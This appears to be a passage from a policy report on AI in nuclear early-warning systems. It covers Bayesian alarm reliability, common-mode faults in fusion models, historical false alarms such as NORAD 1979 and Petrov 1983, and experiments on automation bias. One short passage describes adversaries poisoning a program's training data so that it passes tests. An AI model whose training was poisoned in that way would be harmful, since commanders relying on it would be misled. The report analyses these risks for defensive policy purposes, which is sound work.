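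To find out whether 2% was right, rather than 10%, analysts would need to observe dozens of similar crises, and there have been none. Peters sensibly wants commanders to treat the model as one input among several, but a precise figure that nobody can check is a good example of what Shanahan fears.

The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises a different doubt, arguing that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to surrender their most important decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. That is probably true, but it does not answer Shanahan's argument, because a president who would never take advice from a program may still accept a briefing without knowing that a program produced half of it.

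### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to say how much confidence an alarm deserves. It needs three quantities: the chance of an attack before the alarm (p), the chance that the sensor reports a real attack (d), and the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none (f). Then:

chance that the alarm is real = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

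The top line counts true alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms, true and false.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms would be real.

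A sensor that detects 99% of real attacks is therefore wrong about 99% of the time when it raises the alarm, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. Detecting every attack would hardly change this, but making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 9%. This supports the optimists, who most want to use AI to filter out false alarms.

In the earlier fusion example, the screen showed 0.86 after starting from even odds of an attack. If the chance of an attack that day were instead one in a million, the same evidence would raise it to only about six in a million. An officer who read 0.86 as the probability of war would then be badly misled, even if all the sensors and software had worked correctly.

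### When two sensors share one program

If a second sensor has the same error rates, and the causes of one sensor's errors don't affect the other, both will report 98 of the 100 attacks. Both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). So 98 of 99 joint alarms, or about 99%, are real, which is the mathematical case for requiring two kinds of sensor.

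The reliability of a joint alarm from two sensors depends on their errors being independent. Suppose that, over 100 million days, two independent sensors would produce 98 real joint alarms and one false one. Now suppose that engineers pass both sensors' data through one fusion model, and that on one day in a million a fault in the model makes both appear to report a missile. That adds 100 false joint alarms, so only 98 of 199, or about 49%, are real.

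| Arrangement | Real attacks reported in 100 million days | False reports | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors read by one fusion model | 98 | 101 | about 49% |

Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several safeguards that were meant to be independent. The fault in the example is a hundred times rarer than a false alarm from either sensor, yet it reduces the odds that the warning is real from near certainty to about even. In both cases, the officer would see two sensors in agreement.

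Better sensors would not solve this problem. Even if neither sensor ever gave a false alarm of its own, the chance of a real attack would stay just below 50%, because the shared fault would still be as common as a real attack. A third sensor read by the same model would add nothing. But if that sensor's crew could report by a separate route and also saw a missile, the chance would rise above 99.9%. A phone call to a radar site can therefore be more useful than a large improvement in the software.

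The alternative is to make the shared fault rarer. For a joint alarm to still have a 90% chance of being real, the fault could occur on no more than about one day in ten million, or once in 27,000 years. No test programme could directly observe a rate that low.

In November 1979, a training tape mistakenly fed into an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces what the sensors would show in one. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the error. Lin's conclusion assumes that the tape's data would reach the AI by the same route as real data. A model connected directly to the radars might have detected no missiles, but that connection would have had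 to bypass the faulty computer.

Sankaran's proposal looks most useful here. A program that checked whether anyone was running an exercise, or whether the radar sites' own records matched the central display, would supply evidence from outside the combined sensor data. It would be hard to evaluate, though. If only 1% of single-sensor alarms are real, a program that called every alarm false would be right 99% of the time but miss every real one.

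The same calculation shows how AI outside the warning system can create the false confidence Shanahan described in the people inside it. The examples so far assumed a one-in-a-million chance of attack, but in a severe crisis an officer might reasonably assume one in 1,000. The same lone alarm, from the same sensor, would then be about 91% likely to be real. If the crisis really is that dangerous, the officer is right to take the alarm more seriously. But if the officer assumed one in 1,000 only because an AI intelligence program mistook a routine exercise for preparations for war, the officer would be about 91% confident in a false alarm that warranted only 1% confidence, although the warning system itself had not changed.

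### How a better machine can let more errors through

The calculation so far leaves out the people who check the alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warning crew receives ten false alarms a year and catches 99% of them. It then misses one every ten years on average. If a new AI filter cuts the false alarms to two a year, but the crew comes to trust the filter and catches only 90% of them, the crew misses one every five years, twice as often as before.

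Uncaught errors equal the number of false alarms multiplied by the share that people miss. A new machine that divides false alarms by some factor therefore makes the arrangement safer only if the share people miss grows by less than that factor. In the example, the machine divides false alarms by five, but the share missed grows tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The break-even miss rate is 5%, so a drop in the crew's success rate from 99% to 95%, which might look trivial in a training report, would cancel the filter's whole benefit.

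A good crew's performance is the easiest to make worse in this way, so the argument against AI is strongest where human checking is already excellent. The argument is weak if the original crew caught only 80% of false alarms. They would have missed two a year without the new filter, and with it they could stop checking altogether and miss no more than that.

A crew might catch a smaller share for several reasons. Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, expected that a system that seemed reliable in peacetime would win its users' trust and then fail in a crisis. The crew would also get less practice, with two false alarms a year instead of ten. Experiments have measured how people rely on AI advice, but the arithmetic depends only on the fact that reliance can change.

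The share of false alarms the crew catches could fall even if nobody became careless. Suppose that eight of the ten false alarms were easy to recognise and the crew caught all of them, while the other two looked very like an attack and the crew caught 95%. If the filter removes the eight easy ones, the crew's success rate drops from 99% to 95%, but the number of uncaught false alarms stays at 0.1 a year. The filter has saved a lot of work without making anyone safer, because it removed only false alarms that the crew was already catching. If the crew then becomes even slightly less careful, more false alarms will go uncaught than before.

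More trust would be partly rational, because each alarm is more likely to be real when there are fewer false ones. If attacks still come on one day in a million, the chance that any given alarm is real rises fivefold, from about one in 27,000 to one in 5,500, but the alarm is still almost certainly false. A crew that noticed the improvement could be right to trust alarms more and still trust them far too much.

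People can also mistakenly reject a real warning. Shanahan says he is just as wary of people who dismiss a machine in favour of gut instinct, which could be equally calamitous in a nuclear crisis. A crew that rejected every alarm would never accept a false one, but it would also miss every attack. A full comparison would therefore have to count the real warnings that people reject as well as the false ones they accept. No comparison of this kind is public for a nuclear warning centre.

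### Why the real error rates are hard to know

Years without an attack provide some evidence about false alarms, because any alarm in those years is false, but they don't show how well a system would detect a real attack. No country has suffered a large missile attack of the kind these systems exist to report. Engineers can measure how well a sensor detects test launches, usually one or a few at a time, but they have to assume that it would do as well against hundreds of missiles, amid jamming and explosions.

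Scharre compared the problem with self-driving cars, which developers can test on the roads where they will operate and which have improved partly through accidents. A warning system cannot learn this way, because its real operating conditions occur only in a nuclear crisis, when an accident could start a war. He also argued that AI systems handle situations outside their training data poorly, and that a nuclear crisis is almost certain to be such a situation.

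*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the US warning system, points out that probabilities calculated from little data may be "fuzzy", and asks how a prudent decision-maker should treat them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) separates two easily confused kinds of uncertainty. Experts may not know how often a detector gives false alarms, and research can reduce that uncertainty. But even if they knew the rate exactly, they could not predict the day of the next false alarm.

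Uncertainty about how often a shared fault occurs makes an alarm less trustworthy, even when the analyst's middle estimate stays the same. If the fusion model fails on one day in 100,000, a joint alarm is only about 9% likely to be real. If it fails on one day in ten million, the figure is about 90%. If an analyst thinks these two rates and the original one in a million are equally likely, the alarm is about 21% likely to be real. The analyst might expect a figure nearer the middle, around 49%, but the calculation uses the average failure rate, which the highest rate pulls up sharply.

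Deliberate deception is harder still to put into a formula. The calculation treats errors as accidents that occur at some steady rate, but an opponent can choose when to cause one. An opponent might try to hide a real attack, imitate one, or cause so many false alarms that crews stopped believing them. It would have strong reason to wait for a crisis, so years of good performance would be weak evidence that the system could resist deception. It would also try to mislead several sensors at once, so the assumption that their errors are independent could fail when people most relied on it.

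Scharre warns that an opponent could tamper with a program's training data so that it appears to work normally in tests. Hays adds that sharing data among allies can spread the problem, because one country's manipulated reports could enter another's assessment. Shanahan expects adversaries to mislead officials too, using fabricated recordings of leaders, which might raise the officials' estimate of the danger before any alarm sounds.

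Older systems have many of the same weaknesses. Opponents could deceive radars long before machine learning, and nobody has good data on how human crews would perform in a nuclear attack either. AI mainly makes weaknesses harder to discover, since nobody can read a trained model as a set of rules. Su and colleagues also note that states fear missing a stealthy attack as well as reacting to a false alarm, and that this fear may push them to adopt AI faster than they can establish its error rates.

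### Where the saved minutes go

Suppose that a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, that detection, confirmation and conferences take ten, and that sending an order takes five. The President then has ten minutes to think. If AI cuts detection, confirmation and conferences to six minutes, the President has 14. With these invented figures, Mineiro's argument is correct and the gain is substantial.

Software cannot remove all of the delay, however, because a radar cannot confirm a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Sankaran gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory, and expects AI to improve speed only incrementally. A program could save more time by declaring an attack from the infrared data alone, but the earlier calculation shows that warnings are less reliable without the second sensor.

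AI can also give earlier warning by reacting to fainter signs. Hays cautions that automated pattern recognition could flag ambiguous signals and trigger premature alerts. The President would then get earlier warnings that were less likely to be real. Scharre asked in the debate whether leaders would trust the algorithm's output or whether it would simply add noise. If the staff saved four minutes but spent three of them arguing about whether to trust the output, they would gain only one minute.

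Organisations may use up the rest of the time saved, as they might with faster planning. If commanders came to expect an answer at the eighth minute because the assessment was ready by the sixth, the new software would shorten the deliberation it was supposed to protect. Hays has a similar concern that faster assessments could strain NATO's consultations on nuclear weapons, which exist so that allies can deliberate. A rule could prevent this, for example by requiring that saved minutes go to checking the warning, but neither Mineiro nor McGuire proposes one.

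Opponents can also shorten the time available for a decision. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors, cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. The commentary does not show where that figure comes from, and infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, so the time lost would mainly be time for radar confirmation. Even so, if better software gives the President four more minutes and a new weapon removes four, he has no more time than before and depends more on the software.

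Faster analysis on one side can also alarm the other. Su and colleagues warn that a state that fears falling behind may adopt a policy of launching on warning, before the first warheads land. Its leaders would then have to decide from sensor reports alone, and a false alarm would become more dangerous for everyone. Both governments could end up with less time to decide, even if they adopted AI to gain time.

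It is also uncertain how much a few extra minutes would improve a decision. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that during the Cuban Missile Crisis the United States discarded many of the most dangerous options proposed in the early days. But President Kennedy's advisers had days to reconsider. Four minutes might be enough to telephone a radar site and hear that its screens were empty, but would not be enough to rethink a strategy.

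The deadline is partly a choice. Lin points out that silo-based missiles create pressure to launch on warning, because an attack could destroy them before they are launched. A country without such missiles would have less reason to act before the first detonation, so an erroneous warning would be less likely to start a war. Lin does not say whether the United States should give them up. But deciding to wait for confirmation could give a president far more time than any software could, as long as enough of the country's forces and communications would survive the attack.

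## What past false alarms and automated-weapon accidents show

No government has published the error rates needed for these calculations. But officials have released records of several false alarms, in which warning systems reported missiles that did not exist, and investigators have studied automated air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft. In several of the false alarms, officers had evidence from other instruments that no missiles were coming. Those cases therefore do not prove that human intuition protects the world from machine error, though people often cite them as proof.

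### The moon over Greenland

The warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose into its beams, and the alarm at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado went to level five, the highest at the time. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, explains that the officers did not believe the alarm because the system was supposed to predict where incoming missiles would land, and no predictions appeared.

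The echo was also far too slow. Thule's radar searched the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower to the upper. Ray does not say how long the officers took to decide, so they may have dismissed the alarm before they had this second clue.

The radar was working and had detected a real object, the moon, but its instructions for interpreting the echoes were faulty. Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had thought of the moon. He reports that the warning had a stated certainty of 99.9%. If so, the figure presumably measured how well the echoes fitted a programmed pattern of attack, and a good fit is little evidence of an attack if the programmers have left out the real cause.

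Thule was also unfinished. Builders had only started work that month on the tracking radar that would help filter out false alarms, and the Air Force did not declare the site ready for automatic operation until January. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles near the antennas, test equipment and orbiting satellites set off new false alarms, and each needed a separate fix.

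Accounts of the mood that day conflict. Wright notes that in some versions officers calmly checked the system, while others mention a "sense of panic". Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. A separate Time article agrees with Ray that the impact points were missing and adds that the computers showed no launch point either.

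### False missiles inside NORAD's computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The system automatically sent the same warning to other command posts. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described what happened next in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

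A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live display. NORAD staff could not tell at once that it was false and began the alert procedure. But within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not have happened in a real mass attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no such missiles. Some of these sensors sent data directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, so the officers there did not depend on NORAD's computer. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

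These direct feeds would have given an AI system the same contradictory evidence, which weakens Lin's prediction that the system would have classified the attack as real. The system would still have needed to give that evidence enough weight.

Lin and many others, including Wright (2015) in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame the false alarm on a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. In its account, software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation moved "inexplicably" into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The failure was possible because people had connected a test computer to the live system, but it is unclear what the software then did.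 NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The false alarm of June 1980 began with a hardware fault. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

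Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the incident for the Senate. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screen.

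Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the attack shown differed from post to post. But the alert lasted about half an hour, partly because of the procedure for ending it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

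Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Chips fail routinely, but this failure could look like an attack only because of how engineers had designed the line-check message. GAO blames a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending, so they had no quick way to find the source of the error. Afterwards NORAD added a display of outgoing messages and changed the line check's format so that it no longer resembled a warning.

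The false attack of 1979 resembled a real raid, so officers at NORAD could not dismiss it on sight, while the random 2s of 1980 made no sense as a plan of attack. An AI program that combined or summarised warnings would be more likely to make the 1979 kind of mistake, showing a coherent false attack that looked the same on every screen. Officers could not rely on such an error looking implausible, so they would need the direct sensor feeds that exposed the error in both years.

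Officers had plenty of practice in dismissing harmless signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to the end of June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference. Two came from real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path, and the other two from the false data of November 1979 and June 1980. Officers knew much less about errors that began inside the computers. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

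Four conferences in 18 months is about one every 140 days. If the chance of an attack on any day were one in a million, as in the earlier example, the chance that any given conference concerned a real attack would be about one in 7,000.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the software misidentified it as rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

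The popular lesson about intuition rests mainly on the Petrov case. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that he acted on "a guess and gut instinct", and that an officer who simply trusted the system might have let a nuclear war begin. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* applies this lesson to AI. It also claims, more broadly than the public record supports, that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems faster and more opaque than Petrov's console.

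Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. In interviews many years later, he also described a gut feeling and said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Soviet ground radars confirmed his judgement by detecting no missiles, but they could not have detected any until some minutes after he made it.

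Petrov's reasoning about numbers was sensible, but it would not have worked everywhere. In November 1979 the display showed the kind of massive attack he expected from a real enemy, so the same test would have made that false alarm more convincing. It would also have led an officer to dismiss a small but genuine attack. Petrov's doubts about an unproven system are a better guide for AI, at least while the software is new, but an officer would find them much harder to justify after ten years without trouble.

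In January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. From its early path, it could have been a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

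The radar and its software had apparently worked, but the signal was misinterpreted. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The crew had detected a real rocket and needed to know whose it was, so scepticism about the machine would not have helped. Sankaran's proposed program, which would look for evidence that an alarm is false, could have helped if someone had given it the Norwegian notice. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

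### When the crews fired

Like nuclear warning officers, air-defence crews have to decide whether an object is hostile, but they do it more often and may have to fire almost immediately. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps direct missiles at them. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a signal they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

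The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and the investigators thought stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. The display made this easier because it gave the altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a battle. The military signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

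The flight lasted about seven minutes. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft harmless. Neither his correct judgement nor the correct data in the *Vincennes*'s own computer stopped the ship from firing.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot missile-defence battery accepted an incorrect software classification and shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the air traffic.

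On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said that its crews had learned to trust the software. The crews had reason to trust it, because Iraq was firing real missiles and Patriots were intercepting them. A nuclear warning officer has much less reason to assume that an alarm is real.

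Giving a human the final decision did not prevent the Patriot or *Vincennes* errors. The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire but almost no time or means to check the system's label for the target. The *Vincennes* crew failed to interpret evidence that was available on their own ship.

### How much intuition explains

| Case | Where the error arose | Evidence against it | Time and outcome |
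|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Software did not exclude the moon | No predicted impact points | Time unrecorded; officers rejected the alarm |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data entered the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Officers rejected it in under six minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Chip failed and software did not check messages | Sensors showed no attack; screens disagreed | Doubt within minutes; alert lasted about half an hour |
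| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Software took sunlight for launches | Only five missiles; untested system | Petrov rejected it within minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Crew did not receive the launch notice | Rocket headed away from Russia | Alarm ended within minutes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Ship's own altitude and identity data | Ship fired about seven minutes after take-off |
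| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified the jet | Little that the crew could see | Crew fired after about a minute |

Only the 1983 case comes close to the popular story. In the other cases, people who rejected a false alarm mostly did so because they could check it against other information. People also helped cause several of the errors by connecting a test computer to a live warning system, rerunning a known fault while the bombers could still receive its output, and failing to pass on Norway's letter.

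Nathan Orlando, in a 2026 article in *Survival*, argues in favour of people deviating from procedure. The false alarms of June 1980 give his argument some support. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and he followed them even though NORAD had reported no launches. Hart and Goldwater defend him, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine does not commit anyone to a strike. That seems right for 3 June, but the second alert, on 6 June, is much harder to defend because the command already knew that the system was producing false missile warnings.

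Strategic Air Command then changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. This made scepticism part of the procedure, which is more dependable than relying on who is on duty. But Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could anticipate every scenario. They also worried that an enemy might send stray data ahead of a real attack, so that crews would be looking for a fault when the missiles came.

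Letting people depart from what the machine indicates can also lead to deaths, as it did when the *Vincennes* crew believed they were under attack although the data indicated an airliner. The case for letting officers deviate is therefore strongest when they would be stopping or delaying an action and have some evidence against the warning. Even then, they could delay the response to a real attack.

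### What so few cases can support

If each of the five nuclear false alarms had carried a one-in-five chance of ending in a nuclear launch, all five would still have ended safely about a third of the time. The record is therefore consistent with both a robust system and a very dangerous one that was lucky. It is also not a fair sample, because if one of these alarms had started a large nuclear war, there might be no historians to study it. The conventional accidents, by contrast, are famous because people died, and nobody has published a matching list of the occasions when Patriot crews correctly overruled their software. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether people or machines are more reliable.

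Americans who examined the same alarms disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false messages of 1979 and 1980 had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a simultaneous Soviet missile test. Wright similarly notes that low tension in 1979 made officers sceptical from the start, and that relations became much worse within months, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

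The archives are incomplete and contradictory. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert in November 1979, but Wright and Kimball (2019) both write that they did. Brown reported within two weeks of the event, which makes his account more credible, but he also had reason to reassure Carter. GAO lists 6 June 1980 among the threat assessment conferences, whereas the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the response below that level.

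In the best-known story from these years, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the June alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another call, about a missile that a radar supposedly detected off Oregon in October 1979. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The Archive published these records more than 40 years later. Russian records are much scarcer, and the story of 1983 depends heavily on Petrov's own memory.

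None of the nuclear warning systems in these cases is known to have used machine learning. Engineers could in principle read their rules and trace their circuits, but they never reproduced the exact failure of 1979. After the June 1980 false alarms, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. A trained model would probably be harder to diagnose. If a model mistook the moon for an attack, engineers could still block the moon's echoes before they reached the model, as they did at Thule, but they would have no list of the other harmless things it might mistake for missiles.

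## What experiments show about people judging with AI advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine. Researchers give many people the same task, make the machine wrong on purpose and count how many follow it. The record of false alarms and accidents cannot show this rate, because nobody counted the times people rejected bad advice. None of the experiments below tested a nuclear warning crew, so their relevance depends on how closely the participants and tasks resemble real crews and their work.

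The researchers look for two opposite tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine when other evidence should prompt doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. A warning officer who accepted a false missile track would make the first error, and one who overlooked a real missile because the software had missed it would make the second. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when an officer dismisses a true warning because it came from a computer.

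### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar in age and education, they used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

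Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. A guide listed three features to check: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. On most rounds, a "team member" then offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

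The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants changed their first answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
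| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) |
| Reported algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the best estimate of automation bias. It comes from 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but their figure rests on about 20 errors. The regression implies that being a cadet cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 60%, though the data would fit a cut of about 20% to 80%.

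### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at judging the machine, but accept that their data cannot prove this. Defense One (2026), however, reported that cadets "can be trained" to be more sceptical. The study did not vary training. It compared two groups that also differed in who had selected them, and the researchers tested the groups three years apart, while chatbots were becoming common. Knowledge of AI also did not predict errors in the regression, which weakens the case that AI education made the difference.

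Another possible explanation for part of the difference, suggested by the practice scores, is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Cadets also changed their answers less often whoever was advising them, which alone would make bad advice less likely to mislead them. How often they accepted correct advice would help show whether they were discerning or just stubborn. The reported figures for algorithm aversion should reveal this, but they seem flawed. Kahn and colleagues count 718 rounds in which the public rejected correct AI advice. If the AI was right about half the time, as the random assignment implies, the public received correct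 advice in only about 800 of the easier rounds. They are very unlikely to have rejected nine out of ten correct identifications. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the participant kept it. The near-equal figures of 45.1% and 44.4% are therefore weak evidence of which group was more averse to algorithms.

The same counts allow a rough check for stubbornness. By subtraction, the public switched to the right answer about 80 times after AI advice and to the wrong one 143 times. Cadets switched to the right answer about 30 times and to the wrong one 20 times, even though they probably started with fewer wrong answers to correct. Cadets seem to have been better than the public at telling good advice from bad, at least on this task.

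Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' habit is sensible, but it didn't help them in the experiment because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often. Early-warning officers who trust certified software more than uncertified software will be right to do so only if the certification covers the conditions they face.

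### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults across the nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The researchers scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest.

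Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make a sceptical officer too trusting, and only further study would correct this. The regression in the West Point paper doesn't settle whether they are right, because it tested for a steady rise or fall with AI knowledge and could have missed a pattern that both rose and fell.

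The curve has limitations, however. It measures how often people changed their answers, so a change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. And the researchers measured people's knowledge but didn't change it, so nobody knows whether teaching novices about AI would move them along the curve.

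### Missing what the machine leaves out

The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their first answer. The clearest evidence on these errors is much older. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

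Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team informed these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although their gauges and map showed the instructions were wrong. On the other 88 events, however, the aid was right, and it raised the average number of correct responses from about 72 to 83.

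Relying on a machine that gets routine events right but a rare one wrong would be a good trade-off in most jobs, but it is a much worse one in nuclear warning, where the rare event may matter more than all the routine ones.

The students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%, yet they still failed to check it. Those who rated it lower made fewer errors, but the overall results show that people can doubt a machine when asked about it and still follow it when busy. A survey in which officers express scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

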